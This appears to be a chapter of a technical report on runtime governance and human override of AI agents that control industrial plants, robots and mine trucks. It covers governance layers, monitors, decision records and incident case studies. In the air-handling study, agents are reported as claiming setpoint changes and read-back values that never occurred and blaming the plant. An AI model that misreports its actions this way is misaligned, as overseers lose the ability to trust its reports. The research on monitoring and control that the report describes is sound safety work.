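Modifying a request keeps the work going, but it can disrupt the rest of the agent's plan. Moving 20 cubic metres takes about 14 minutes at the requested rate and 20 at the reduced one. If the agent has booked a tanker to arrive after 15 minutes, there will not yet be room for the delivery. The layer must therefore report the change to the agent, and it should check the modified request as strictly as the original.

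### A simulated test of a complete layer

Qin and colleagues divide a system into three parts. The agent interprets goals and proposes actions. A *capability package* is a skill the agent can call, such as grasping an object, with a description of its preconditions, required permissions, risk and how to reverse it. The governance layer decides whether the skill may run now. Because the rules are outside the agent, a plant can change them without retraining the agent, and apply stricter ones near people than in a simulation.

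The pipeline has seven stages. The agent interprets its goal and proposes a capability. The layer checks whether the agent may use that capability, and then whether this request satisfies current policy. It launches the action, monitors it, and intervenes if something goes wrong. It then records the result, and the agent plans its next step.

They tested the design on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base, running 1,000 randomised trials for each combination of method and task. In half the trials, the agent attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, something went wrong during an approved action, such as excessive force or a person coming close. They compared the full layer with five alternatives, including their own versions of two published filters, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check a robot's plans only before it acts.

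| Method | Unauthorised actions stopped | Violations detected during execution | Violations after which unsafe action continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
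| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The full layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but each of the two filters stopped just as many. The layer's advantage came after an action had started. Removing the component that watches the action returned unsafe continuation to 100%, and removing the component that manages recovery reduced successful recoveries to 31.1%.

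Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can bypass the layer, and they confirm this with their logs. Nearly 4% of unauthorised actions still passed every check, so even a layer that cannot be bypassed depends on the quality of its rules.

Returning the robot to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills have no reverse action. The recovery figure must therefore mostly reflect other methods, such as retries.

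The researchers simulated human approval by drawing a "yes" or "no" at random. With the approval gate in place, the layer blocked every high-risk request that lacked a "yes", and without the gate, every such request went ahead. This shows that the gate works, but the test did not measure whether a real supervisor would approve the right requests.

The checks took less than a microsecond in the simulation. Messages between real robot components would add perhaps 100 to 500 microseconds, which is fast enough for a tank but too slow for some motor controls. If the layer crashes, all actions halt by default, which the researchers acknowledge can cause failures of its own. On the tank, the PLC's fixed rule should take over instead. The researchers have not yet tested the layer on a physical robot.

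### Missed violations and needless interruptions

The detection rate of 61.3% largely reflects an assumption built into the simulation. The researchers gave the monitoring component a preset chance of noticing a violation, from 0.3 in the most relaxed setting to 0.9 in the strictest, with an average of 0.6. When they raised the chance to 1 in every setting, the layer detected 96.4% of violations and no unsafe action continued.

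They kept it lower because a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. That is true of most real detectors, but the simulation did not measure false alarms during execution, so it cannot show how sensitive a detector should be.

Suppose the layer checks the tank's running process every minute, or about 526,000 times a year, and ten real violations occur each year.

| Setting | Violations caught | Needless interruptions a year |
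|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 95%, false alarm in 1 check in 1,000 | 9.5 | 526 |
| Relaxed: catches 60%, false alarm in 1 check in 100,000 | 6 | 5 |

If a needless interruption costs €500 and a missed violation costs €50,000, the relaxed setting is cheaper, at about €203,000 a year against €288,000. If a missed violation costs €100,000, the sensitive setting is cheaper, at about €313,000 against €403,000. Before choosing, the plant's operators need to know the detector's false-alarm rate, which they can measure by running it for a few months without letting it stop anything. They may also choose different settings for different dangers.

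The simulated layer was worst at detecting people close to the robot, which it did only 24.8% of the time. It checked for them only in settings where people were supposed to be present. A plant that copied this design would have missed the repair crew that went into the bund on a Sunday night.

Needless refusals before an action are easier to measure. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) wrote 230 household and navigation commands for robots, some safe, some unsafe and some ambiguous. In their SafeGate system, a language model lists the possible hazards and any missing information. The system then follows fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask a person.

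SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o, the language model SafeGate uses, also authorised no unsafe commands when it made the whole decision itself, but it authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones. Operators would soon look for a way around a checker that blocked about half of their safe commands. SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, only 28.3% of which it referred to a person.

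In this test RoboGuard authorised 39% of the unsafe commands, whereas the imitation of it in the robot-arm simulation stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. The tests differ greatly, and in each case the researchers designed both the test and a competing system. A plant would do better to test a checker on the plant's own requests than to rely on either figure.

### Agents on real equipment

Some operators already change machine settings through a language model, with no safety check between the model and the controller. Taukoor and colleagues cite a spray-coating machine whose published design has no such check.

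Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested agents behind a safety layer on a working air-handling plant at a Korean research institute. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) runs its commercial equipment. The agents had to bring the chamber's temperature or dew point (a measure of humidity) into a target range. For each command, the layer checked whether the agent could change that setting, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed anything, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. It then wrote the value, read it back and logged the result.

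The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. The layer refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of the refused commands concerned a setting that was off limits for that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step.

The 41% refusal rate is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers deliberately did not tell the agents which setting they could change. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air. The agents were mostly following sensible engineering advice, but the rules for the run did not permit those changes. An agent that knows a plant well will find more settings that could help it reach its goal, so it needs enforced permissions at least as much as one that knows little.

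More worryingly, in at least four runs the agents reported changes they had not made. In one, an agent issued no command for over three hours while reporting five changes, four with values it had supposedly read back. When it found that the setting had not changed, it attributed this to the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

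Laboratories have built similar gates around expensive equipment:

- In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a machine that deposits thin films. The machine's control software enforces the agent's permissions, and a person issues a token for each sensitive operation. Nobody has yet tried to break the protection deliberately, and some rules, including human authorisation for a new pair of materials, are still written policy that the machine does not enforce.
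- *APEXA* (2026) describes agents at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. Software checks position, speed and other limits before every motor command, and refuses to present a result unless the agent really executed the step behind it.
- *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) puts a gate in front of a trapped-ion experiment. The design assumes that faulty reasoning or hostile text in a log could lead the agent to write unsafe commands, so the gate does not depend on its cooperation.

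These results are encouraging evidence that a gate can sit between an agent and real hardware while useful work continues. The air-handling test is the closest to industrial use, but it covered only 14 short runs at one plant, and a mistake there would not have released a toxic chemical.

### What a decision record must contain

A record is useful if someone who was not there can use it to work out what happened and who is accountable. The layer might store the following record after the agent requests a fast transfer.

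| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Ordering agent, 02:14: move 20 cubic metres to the spare tank at 1.4 per minute |
| Earlier steps | Agent read the delivery schedule, then booked a tanker for 03:00 |
| Data | Both gauges 3.6 metres, spare tank 40% full, readings two seconds old |
| Versions | Agent's model, instructions and list of tools |
| Rule in force | Transfer rule, version 7, clause 2 |
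| Authority | No approval on file, and the name of the supervisor on duty |
| Decision | Modified to 1 cubic metre per minute |
| Outcome | Flow meter read 1, transfer ended at 02:34 |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends a checker that always gives the same answer to the same inputs and records which policy clause it applied. An operator who wants to challenge a decision can then reproduce it and trace it to that clause. If the clause is wrong, the engineer knows what to change.

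The agent's own choice cannot be reliably reproduced in this way. Taukoor and colleagues put each of 50 cases to the model Qwen 2.5 14B five times, with the rules but not the machine's state. The model gave the same answer all five times in only 19 cases. The record therefore has to store what the agent requested, because asking it again may produce a different request.

The record should take the outcome from the flow meter, because a command to pump doesn't prove that anything moved. It should also include refused requests, since ten refusals in one night could mean that the agent is confused, that an outsider is manipulating it, or that the rule is too strict.

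Anyone who might be at fault should also be unable to edit the record. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) calls for records that reveal tampering. One way is to store with each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The plant must keep a copy of the latest code elsewhere, or an intruder could recalculate all the codes to hide a change.

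### Approving, testing and reversing an update

Kang and colleagues also require updates to be governed, versioned and reversible, and every model, rule and policy to be traceable from design to retirement. Their framework is conceptual and does not specify how a plant should test an update.

The plant first has to decide which changes to the agent need approval. A new neural network obviously does, but a change in the agent's instructions can matter as much. When Taukoor and colleagues added written rules to the input of Mistral Small 24B without changing the model itself, it allowed 31 of 49 harmless commands that it had previously refused. In the tests by Joo and Kim, removing one lesson about a past incident from the agent's background text made its diagnoses of that type of incident noticeably worse. Approval should therefore cover the model, instructions, background text, tools and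 policy rules as a whole.

The process engineer, who decides whether to install a new package, can test it in stages, each with more at stake than the last:

1. **Replay.** The new version handles past nights and some invented emergencies. The tests should include pairs in which the same request is right in one state of the plant and wrong in another.
2. **Shadow running.** It receives live data and proposes actions, but the layer forwards none of them. The engineer compares its proposals with what the old version did.
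3. **Limited use.** It controls real transfers at a reduced maximum rate, on day shifts only.
4. **Full use.** It works within its normal permissions.

A month of replayed nights is weak evidence about rare failures, as was the distillation column's year of good operation. The invented emergencies matter more because the engineer can run a hundred of them in an afternoon.

Changes to the PLC's own program need even stricter approval, especially if an AI wrote them. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an AI assistant that writes PLC programs for a small sorting machine. The assistant can give advice freely and show code on request, but an engineer has to start the compilation and explicitly approve sending the program to the controller.

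To make an update reversible, the plant keeps the complete previous package and practises restoring it. The old neural network alone may not work with the new instructions or tools. The engineer should also decide beforehand what will trigger a return to the old version, such as a doubling of refused requests or any breach of the operating envelope. Unless the old version has a known security hole, it makes sense to let the operator order the return herself at any hour, while only the engineer can approve a move to a newer version.

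Restoring the old version does not undo what the new one did. The liquid is still in the spare tank, and the supplier still has the orders. The engineer has to go through the records of decisions made since the update and deal with every action that still has an effect.

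## Stopping and overriding a running system

An operator who sees liquid pouring into the wrong tank needs an override, an intervention that replaces or cancels what the system would otherwise do. Checks made beforehand and records kept afterwards do not help her at that moment. The simplest override is a stop, which comes in several forms.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, explains the three categories in its guidance on motor drives:

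- **Category 0:** cut the power immediately. A motor then coasts to a halt without braking.
- **Category 1:** bring the machine to a halt under control, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a halt under control and leave the power on.

A Category 0 stop can be the slowest kind, because it immediately cuts the power a motor could use to brake itself. This matters on calender rolls, heavy rollers that press material into sheets and can drag in a worker's hand. A Category 1 stop, which keeps the power on for braking, would stop the rolls sooner, but it relies on electronics that may have failed. DGUV warns that a single fault in the drive can weaken or remove its braking, so some machines also need a mechanical brake.

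Category 2 suits a machine tool that has to hold an exact position while someone measures the workpiece. The standard does not allow it for an emergency stop, which must end with the power off. Without power, an arm or press that moves vertically could fall under its own weight, and DGUV calls mechanical brakes indispensable for such machines.

### What an emergency stop must do

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the design rules for emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop at any time and in every operating mode. The stop overrides all other functions, but it must not impair protective ones such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It lasts until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine.

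ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first having to consider the consequences. The designer must therefore ensure that the stop creates no new hazard and needs no further intervention. This can mean using a fixed shutdown sequence or keeping some equipment running, such as the magnetic clamp that holds a workpiece.

The designer must also decide how much each button stops. ISO's default is that a button stops the whole machine, with exceptions where stopping everything linked to it could create further hazards. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a stop control to also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if left running.

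The tank's stop button closes the inlet and, if the upstream unit cannot stop, opens the line to the spare tank. The button should be wired directly to the valves, not through the AI controller, so that it works whatever the AI does.

### When cutting the power is the wrong act

A blast furnace stays dangerously hot after production stops, so its cooling water has to keep flowing. On 8 November 2001, the cooling systems of a furnace failed at the Corus steelworks in Port Talbot, Wales, and water entered the furnace. The explosion lifted the 5,000-tonne structure about 75 centimetres, killed three workers and seriously injured 12 other people, according to the British safety magazine SHP.

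SHP attributes the explosion to the cooling failure, not to a badly designed stop. But a stop button that also switched off the cooling pumps could create a similar danger. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes that a risk assessment, not the needs of production, should determine how reliable a furnace's cooling water must be.

A chemical reactor can leave even less room for error. An exothermic reaction gives off heat, and a higher temperature usually speeds it up, so it produces heat faster. Suppose that without cooling, a batch warms by 1.5°C per minute at first and the rate doubles with every 10°C. The first 10°C takes about five minutes, the second about two and a half, and the third just over one. Cutting all the power would stop the cooling pump and the stirrer when the operator most needs them. A better emergency stop closes the feed of fresh chemicals and keeps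 the pump and stirrer running on backup power. If the temperature still rises, the plant can inject a substance that halts the reaction.

Disconnecting a generator from a power grid can protect the generator but endanger the rest of the grid. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage goes outside the range they can tolerate. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that fast voltage rises and a cascade of such disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Only someone responsible for the whole grid can therefore define a safe state for it.

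### Alternatives to shutting down

Robots have no universally safe stop either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing and one carrying a load. Such a machine may need to move to a stable position or set the load down before it stops. An industrial plant usually has several responses short of shutdown. The table shows them for the tank.

| Response | On the tank | When it helps | Weak point |
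|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Halve the amount by which inflow exceeds outflow | The readings look odd but there is time to check | The level keeps rising |
| Hold | Match the inflow to the outflow | Someone needs time to investigate | Depends on accurate flow meters |
| Restrict to reversible actions | Allow transfers to the spare tank, forbid mixing chemicals | The AI's choices are in doubt but the equipment works | Reversing an action may take hours or fail |
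| Switch to a fallback controller | The PLC follows its fixed rule | The AI or the network has failed | A dirty gauge misleads the PLC too |
| Hand to manual | The operator sets the valve | She understands something the software does not | She needs time to take in the situation |
| Shut down | Close the inlet and divert the upstream flow | A limit is close, or nothing else has worked | The waterworks may run short |

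Slowing a system down gives the operator more time. For example, halving an excess inflow of 1 cubic metre per minute extends the time between the alarm and the trip from ten minutes to twenty.

The responses do not have to come in this order. If the flow meters are suspect, holding the level won't help, and the plant should skip to closing the inlet. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that high-risk work should not continue unchanged merely because nobody has identified the fault. A timer in the PLC can apply this rule by closing the inlet if the operator has not chosen a response within three minutes of the alarm.

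Restricting an AI agent to reversible actions also has limits. In the simulated robot tests by Qin and colleagues, returning to an earlier safe state worked only about half the time. Repeated attempts can also do damage, even if each one fails harmlessly, because wear and delay add up. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends capping the number of retries. It also recommends keeping enough energy in reserve for a safe recovery, because a robot with a flat battery can no longer use most of the options in the table.

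### How much time there is

An override works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act < time to harm

The time to act includes the physical response, such as a valve closing or a truck slowing down. For a vehicle, distances are easier to compare than times.

A driverless mine truck travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) that can brake at 2 m/s² has a braking distance of about 48 metres, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The truck continues at full speed during any delay before braking. The delays here are illustrative.

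| | Remote operator | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Distance covered during the delay | 69.4 m | 6.9 m |
| Braking distance | 48.2 m | 48.2 m |
| Total distance to standstill | about 118 m | about 55 m |

If a rock is lying 80 metres ahead, automatic braking stops the truck with 25 metres to spare. If the remote operator brakes instead, the truck hits the rock at about 44 km/h. A faster network would help little if the operator spends most of the five seconds noticing the rock and deciding what to do. Limiting the truck to 37 km/h would let the operator stop it in time but would slow haulage.

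On a wet slope where the truck brakes at only 1 m/s², the braking distance at 50 km/h doubles to 96 metres, and even automatic braking cannot stop the truck in time. The speed limit therefore has to depend on the surface and the load.

Average delays are also misleading. An operator who usually responds in five seconds may take twelve when another truck needs attention, and in that time the first truck travels 167 metres without braking. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires local protection to respond before a detected hazard becomes unrecoverable, and it rejects average delay as a measure for safety functions.

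These figures give a practical reason for the Defense Innovation Board's definition of governable to include the words "human or automated", which the Pentagon later dropped. A remote operator may have time to correct a tank that fills over ten minutes. People have to control the truck in advance, by setting its speed limit and deciding when the brakes must act without them.

### How often an override works

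Even with enough time, every step has to succeed. Suppose the operator detects a dangerous situation 90% of the time. When she does, she makes the right decision in time 80% of the time. The command then reaches the equipment 99% of the time, and the equipment obeys 99.9% of the time. These figures are illustrative too. The chance that the whole chain works is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.71

The override fails in about 29 cases out of 100, while a safety function may fail in no more than 10, even at the lowest safety integrity level. This supports ISO's rule that an emergency stop may complement other safeguards but never replace them.

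The calculation also shows where to spend money. A perfect network and a perfect valve would raise the result only from 0.71 to 0.72. Raising detection to 0.99 and timely decisions to 0.95, perhaps with a second gauge and a clearer alarm, would raise it to 0.93.

A second operator with the same success rate would reduce the failures from 29 in 100 to about 8 in 100 only if the two operators' errors were independent. Both may be reading the same faulty gauge, so their errors are likely to coincide. An automatic trip that uses its own switch helps much more. If the trip fails one time in 200 and its failures are independent of the operator's, both fail together about once in 700 cases. The human override is still worth having, since the trip alone would fail more than three times as often.

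### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. In both, a false sensor reading caused software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the override that Boeing relied on did not save the aircraft.

The software, MCAS, was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. It took the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to about nine seconds at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the column interrupted this kind of automatic movement on earlier 737s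 but did not stop MCAS.

To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it should not and then flip two cutout switches between their seats. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the crew faced several apparent problems at once.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about three seconds. A US congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

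The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely. On the fatal flight, which lasted about 11 minutes, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to keep the nose up. Indonesian investigators also found maintenance errors and poor coordination between the pilots, so the design of the override was one of several causes.

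Boeing had already warned airlines about the problem when the Ethiopian crew flew, and the crew used the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. On earlier 737s, pilots could switch off the automatic movement of the stabiliser and keep their own electric control of it, but on the MAX the switches cut off both. The pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, and the aircraft was flying so fast, with the engines still near take-off power, that they could not turn the wheel far enough. Less than three minutes later they apparently restored the electric control. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft hit the ground.

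This override failed at almost every stage, in ways that a bigger cutout switch would not have fixed. The fault was hard to recognise, the time allowed for a decision was unrealistic, and the correct action took away the tool the pilots needed to recover.

The US regulator let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing made three main changes to the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large. It can also never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. The regulator also required simulator training. The limit on stabiliser movement is probably the best of these changes as override design, because it lets pilots counter MCAS with the action they would take anyway.

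### When people override the safety system

People also switch off protection that should have stayed on. They may need to test a switch, start up a plant that the safety system keeps shutting down, or get at a jammed part behind a guard. The EU regulation requires guards to be hard to bypass and to allow essential maintenance, if possible without being removed. The second requirement may well prevent more bypasses than the first, since workers have less reason to defeat a guard that doesn't get in their way.

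Where a machine has to run with its protection disabled, the regulation sets four conditions that apply together:

- All other operating modes are off.
- Dangerous parts move only while someone keeps a control pressed.
- They move only under reduced risk, for example slowly, and cannot set off a linked sequence.
- Nobody can start a dangerous movement by touching a sensor.

DGUV describes a three-position hand-held switch that suits such work. The machine moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the worker lets go or clenches the hand in panic.

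A process plant can manage the same problem with a bypass permit. If a technician needs to disconnect the tank's level switch for an hour to test it, the permit might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function bypassed | Level switch that trips at 4.5 metres |
| Reason | Annual test |
| Time limit | 10:00 to 11:00, with a warning at 10:50 |
| Substitute protection | Level held below 3 metres, AI controller off, a person at the inlet valve watching the second gauge |
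| Approval | Process engineer and site manager |
| Proof of return to service | Technician raises liquid to the switch in a test chamber and sees the valve close |

The time limit matters because a forgotten bypass has no visible effect on the process. If the trip normally fails one time in 200, an hour's bypass hardly changes its average chance of failure over a year. A bypass forgotten for a month disables the trip for that whole month and raises the yearly average to about one in 11.

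If a time limit exists only on paper, people can forget both the limit and the bypass. The safety system can enforce the limit by ending the bypass automatically at 11:00. If the level switch is still disassembled then, the system detects the missing signal and closes the inlet. Some production is lost, but the automatic cutoff gives the technician a strong reason to finish or ask for an extension.

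A second approval helps only if the second person checks the request independently. If an engineer and a manager each overlook one in ten dangerous requests, together they would miss one in a hundred if they check independently, but still one in ten if the manager signs because the engineer already has. Slow approvals are also dangerous, because a tired technician can bypass a switch with a short piece of wire rather than wait.

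A plant should count how often staff bypass each device. If they bypass the same level switch every week, replacing the switch will prevent more bypasses than requiring another approval signature.

### Overrides that always win and limits nobody can cross

The tank's operator may always stop the filling, but nobody may override the trip. Under this rule, people's ability to overrule the machine, which the 737 MAX seems to show they must always have, rarely conflicts with the need to limit that ability, which bypassed safety switches seem to show. Similarly, the EU regulation bars both operators and the machine from changing a safety function's settings where the change could be hazardous.

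As at Warsaw, a fixed limit can be wrong in an emergency that its designers did not foresee. If a fire broke out beside the spare tank while the upstream unit was still producing, the top half metre of the main tank might be the safest place for the liquid, but the trip would prevent the operator from using it.

But the operator would be deciding under stress, perhaps from a dirty gauge, and acting through a chain that may fail 29 times in 100. An override that always takes precedence would also do so for anyone who gains access to it, and it would have helped the attackers who reached the safety controllers in Saudi Arabia. For the tank, avoiding these risks seems worth the loss of a half metre that is rarely useful.

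A machine should have the final say only where a mistaken intervention is tolerable. If the tank's trip acts by mistake, liquid flows into the spare tank and the plant loses a few hours' production, but when MCAS acted by mistake, it could crash the aircraft. Where no intervention is reliably harmless, as on an aircraft or a grid, people need to be able to overrule the machine and still have the means to recover.

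If a plant has no spare tank and the upstream unit cannot stop, neither closing the tank's inlet nor leaving it open is safe. Giving the operator or the machine the final say would not make the tank safe, because the plant would still need somewhere to send the liquid.

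## Handing over control, losing contact and restarting

After an operator stops a machine, someone has to decide when it may restart and who will control it. In two incidents at Australian mines, driverless trucks stopped without trouble during a communications failure, then started moving again while workers were on the ground nearby.

### What changes hands in a transfer of control

ISO/IEC defines a transfer of control as a change in who or what controls the system. The old controller hands over *control points*, the parts of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a component that receives signals. The *span of control* is the subset of these points that serves a particular purpose. To manage the tank's level, for example, the operator needs the inflow setting and the stop button, but not the settings of the AI's demand forecast.

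In a transfer, one controller releases a set of control points (*disengagement*) and another takes them over (*engagement*), possibly with a confirmation. Both steps leave the valve where it is. Suppose the AI controller has set the inflow 1 cubic metre per minute above the outflow and releases control at 02:00, but the operator takes over only at 02:04. Nobody is in control for those four minutes, and the level rises by 20 centimetres.

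An overlap is also dangerous, because the AI would replace the operator's setting with its own every minute. The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses this by requiring that using one control position lock out all the others, except their stop controls. On the tank, the AI could keep control of the inflow until the operator confirms that she is ready. The PLC would then switch control to her in one step, starting from the current inflow so that the valve does not jump. If she hasn't confirmed within a minute, the PLC's fixed rule would take over.

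ISO/IEC warns that when control is transferred, the software may have no evidence that the operator is at her screen, and she may not know what the software was about to do. A transfer also takes time and energy and can have side effects on the surroundings. ISO/IEC wants designers to keep all three within reasonable limits and to interrupt the operator and the software as little as possible.

People can manage these transfers only if they can tell the system's states apart. ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's work, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people and be reachable through defined operations. It counts uncertain states as unsafe, which would include a truck that has stopped when nobody knows why.

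### Two trucks that had not lost contact

DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's mining regulator at the time, describes such a case. The events unfolded in this order:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for a driverless fleet failed, and some vehicles lost contact.
2. The haulage system projected a "safety bubble" around vehicles that had lost contact, a zone that other trucks had to keep out of. Two driverless trucks stopped because of these bubbles, although their own links still worked.
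3. Staff believed that the two trucks had also lost contact and could not resume by themselves. They sent two operators to drive the trucks manually and started deactivating vehicles in the area.
4. While the operators were moving to board, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact. Its bubble disappeared.
5. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded two horn blasts and drove forward.
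6. One operator climbed into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks had been in *exception* mode, in which they are unsafe to approach, and the operators needed them in *suspended* mode. DMIRS does not explain how a truck enters or leaves suspended mode, so the entries for that mode below follow the ordinary meaning of "suspended".

| State | What keeps the truck from driving itself | What ends the state |
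|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Nothing | A condition in the software, or a person's order |
| Exception | A condition in the software, here another vehicle's bubble | The condition disappears |
| Suspended | A person's order | A person's release |
| Manual | A driver in control | The driver hands control back |

A safe recovery would have followed the first of these paths, but the trucks followed the second:

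autonomous → exception → suspended → manual

autonomous → exception → autonomous

The trucks went from exception back to autonomous without anyone deciding that they should. Someone had deactivated a light vehicle, which probably looked like a way to make the area safer, but doing so removed the only thing holding the trucks in place.

DMIRS lists several contributing causes. The operators did not look at the lights that showed each truck's mode, and earlier communication faults may have made them less alert to the danger. Staff could override functions that the designers had intended as critical safety controls. The trucks did not detect that anyone was about to board.

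The horn gave the operators a chance to escape, but a horn gives people very little time to move. A newer code of practice, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), recommends two beeps and a five-second delay before a vehicle moves forward. At a normal walking pace, a person covers about 7 metres in that time, roughly the width of a large mine truck, but someone halfway up the ladder is less likely to get clear. Under the same code, pedestrians are never to approach operating equipment.

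Staff could have exposed the mistaken belief by sending each truck an order to suspend itself. An acknowledgement would have shown that the truck's link still worked, and the truck would also have been suspended.

The regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, had already identified this danger. Its *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) listed the risks of accidental switching between modes and of remote restarts by people who cannot tell what is happening around the vehicle. It advised mines to plan procedures for checking, clearing and acknowledging each change of mode. The document's definition of a safe state fits this incident better than ISO/IEC's, because it depends on whether a hazardous event is unlikely *if autonomous activity continues*. Under that definition, the two trucks would not have been in a safe state even while stationary.

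### The collision at Goonyella Riverside

In August 2023 a driverless truck hit an excavator at Goonyella Riverside, a coal mine in Queensland. The truck was already in position for loading when the driverless circuit lost communications. According to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023), the excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As he was going back to it, communications returned and the truck started reversing towards the excavator. He could not move the boom away in time. The truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the digging arm, but nobody was hurt.

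Jacques le Roux, the state's chief inspector of coal mines, said the equipment had no defects, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly. If he is right, repairs would not have prevented the collision. The truck moved automatically when the link returned, and nobody had checked where the excavator operator was.

Mines cannot assume that a driverless zone is empty. Australia's Mining Monthly explained that no manufacturer had managed to automate loading, so the excavator needed a person in its cab. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), people also enter driverless zones to inspect and repair machines, maintain roads and change shifts on manually controlled equipment. The regulator wants mines to assess the risks of approaching a machine to recover it, selecting its mode and isolating it.

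A machine can also make a dangerous second movement when its link is working. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her more than 20 feet. Yates, who cites both this case and Goonyella, stresses that the robotaxi was connected throughout.

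The evidence from an earlier collision is weaker. *Not so autonomous*, a Mining.com news report, describes a driverless truck that hit a parked one at low speed at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, apparently after a Wi-Fi outage. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the haulage system had failed.

### Restart rules and the hazards they create

Several rules would have prevented the two Australian events, but each can create its own hazard or obstruction. The Queensland inspectorate raised contacting operators before a restart and detecting an empty seat as questions for mines to discuss.

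| Rule | Event it would have blocked | New problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody approaches a truck until it shows that it is suspended | Western Australia | A truck that really has lost contact cannot receive the order | A switch on the truck that people can reach without entering its path |
| Deactivating a vehicle leaves its bubble in place until someone has accounted for the people nearby | Western Australia | A leftover bubble may block a road that an ambulance needs | The control room can clear it after a check on site |
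| A restored link permits communication but not movement | Goonyella | Trucks stay on roads and slopes, and many need release at once | Release them one at a time |
| The excavator operator confirms before a truck moves | Goonyella | The operator may confirm while a mechanic is still outside | Everyone on the ground has to confirm separately |
| An empty excavator seat blocks the truck | Goonyella | Someone may put a bag on the seat to keep loading going | Use the sensor only in addition to the operator's confirmation |

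The third rule could do harm if a mine applied it to every stop. Suppose a mine has 50 trucks and each pauses 20 times in a 12-hour shift, mostly to let another vehicle pass. A controller who had to release every truck would do so 1,000 times, or once every 43 seconds, and would soon be releasing trucks without checking. Trucks that stop for crossing traffic should therefore resume by themselves, while those that stop because of a communications failure, or because a person might be nearby, should wait for a release.

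The person who gives the release also needs to see the area. Sending someone out on foot puts another person near the trucks, but a controller in a distant office may miss a mechanic behind a wheel. DMIRS suggests that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote driving or a "follow me" mode, so that no one would have to board them. Remote driving needs a working link, so it would not help with a truck that has lost contact.

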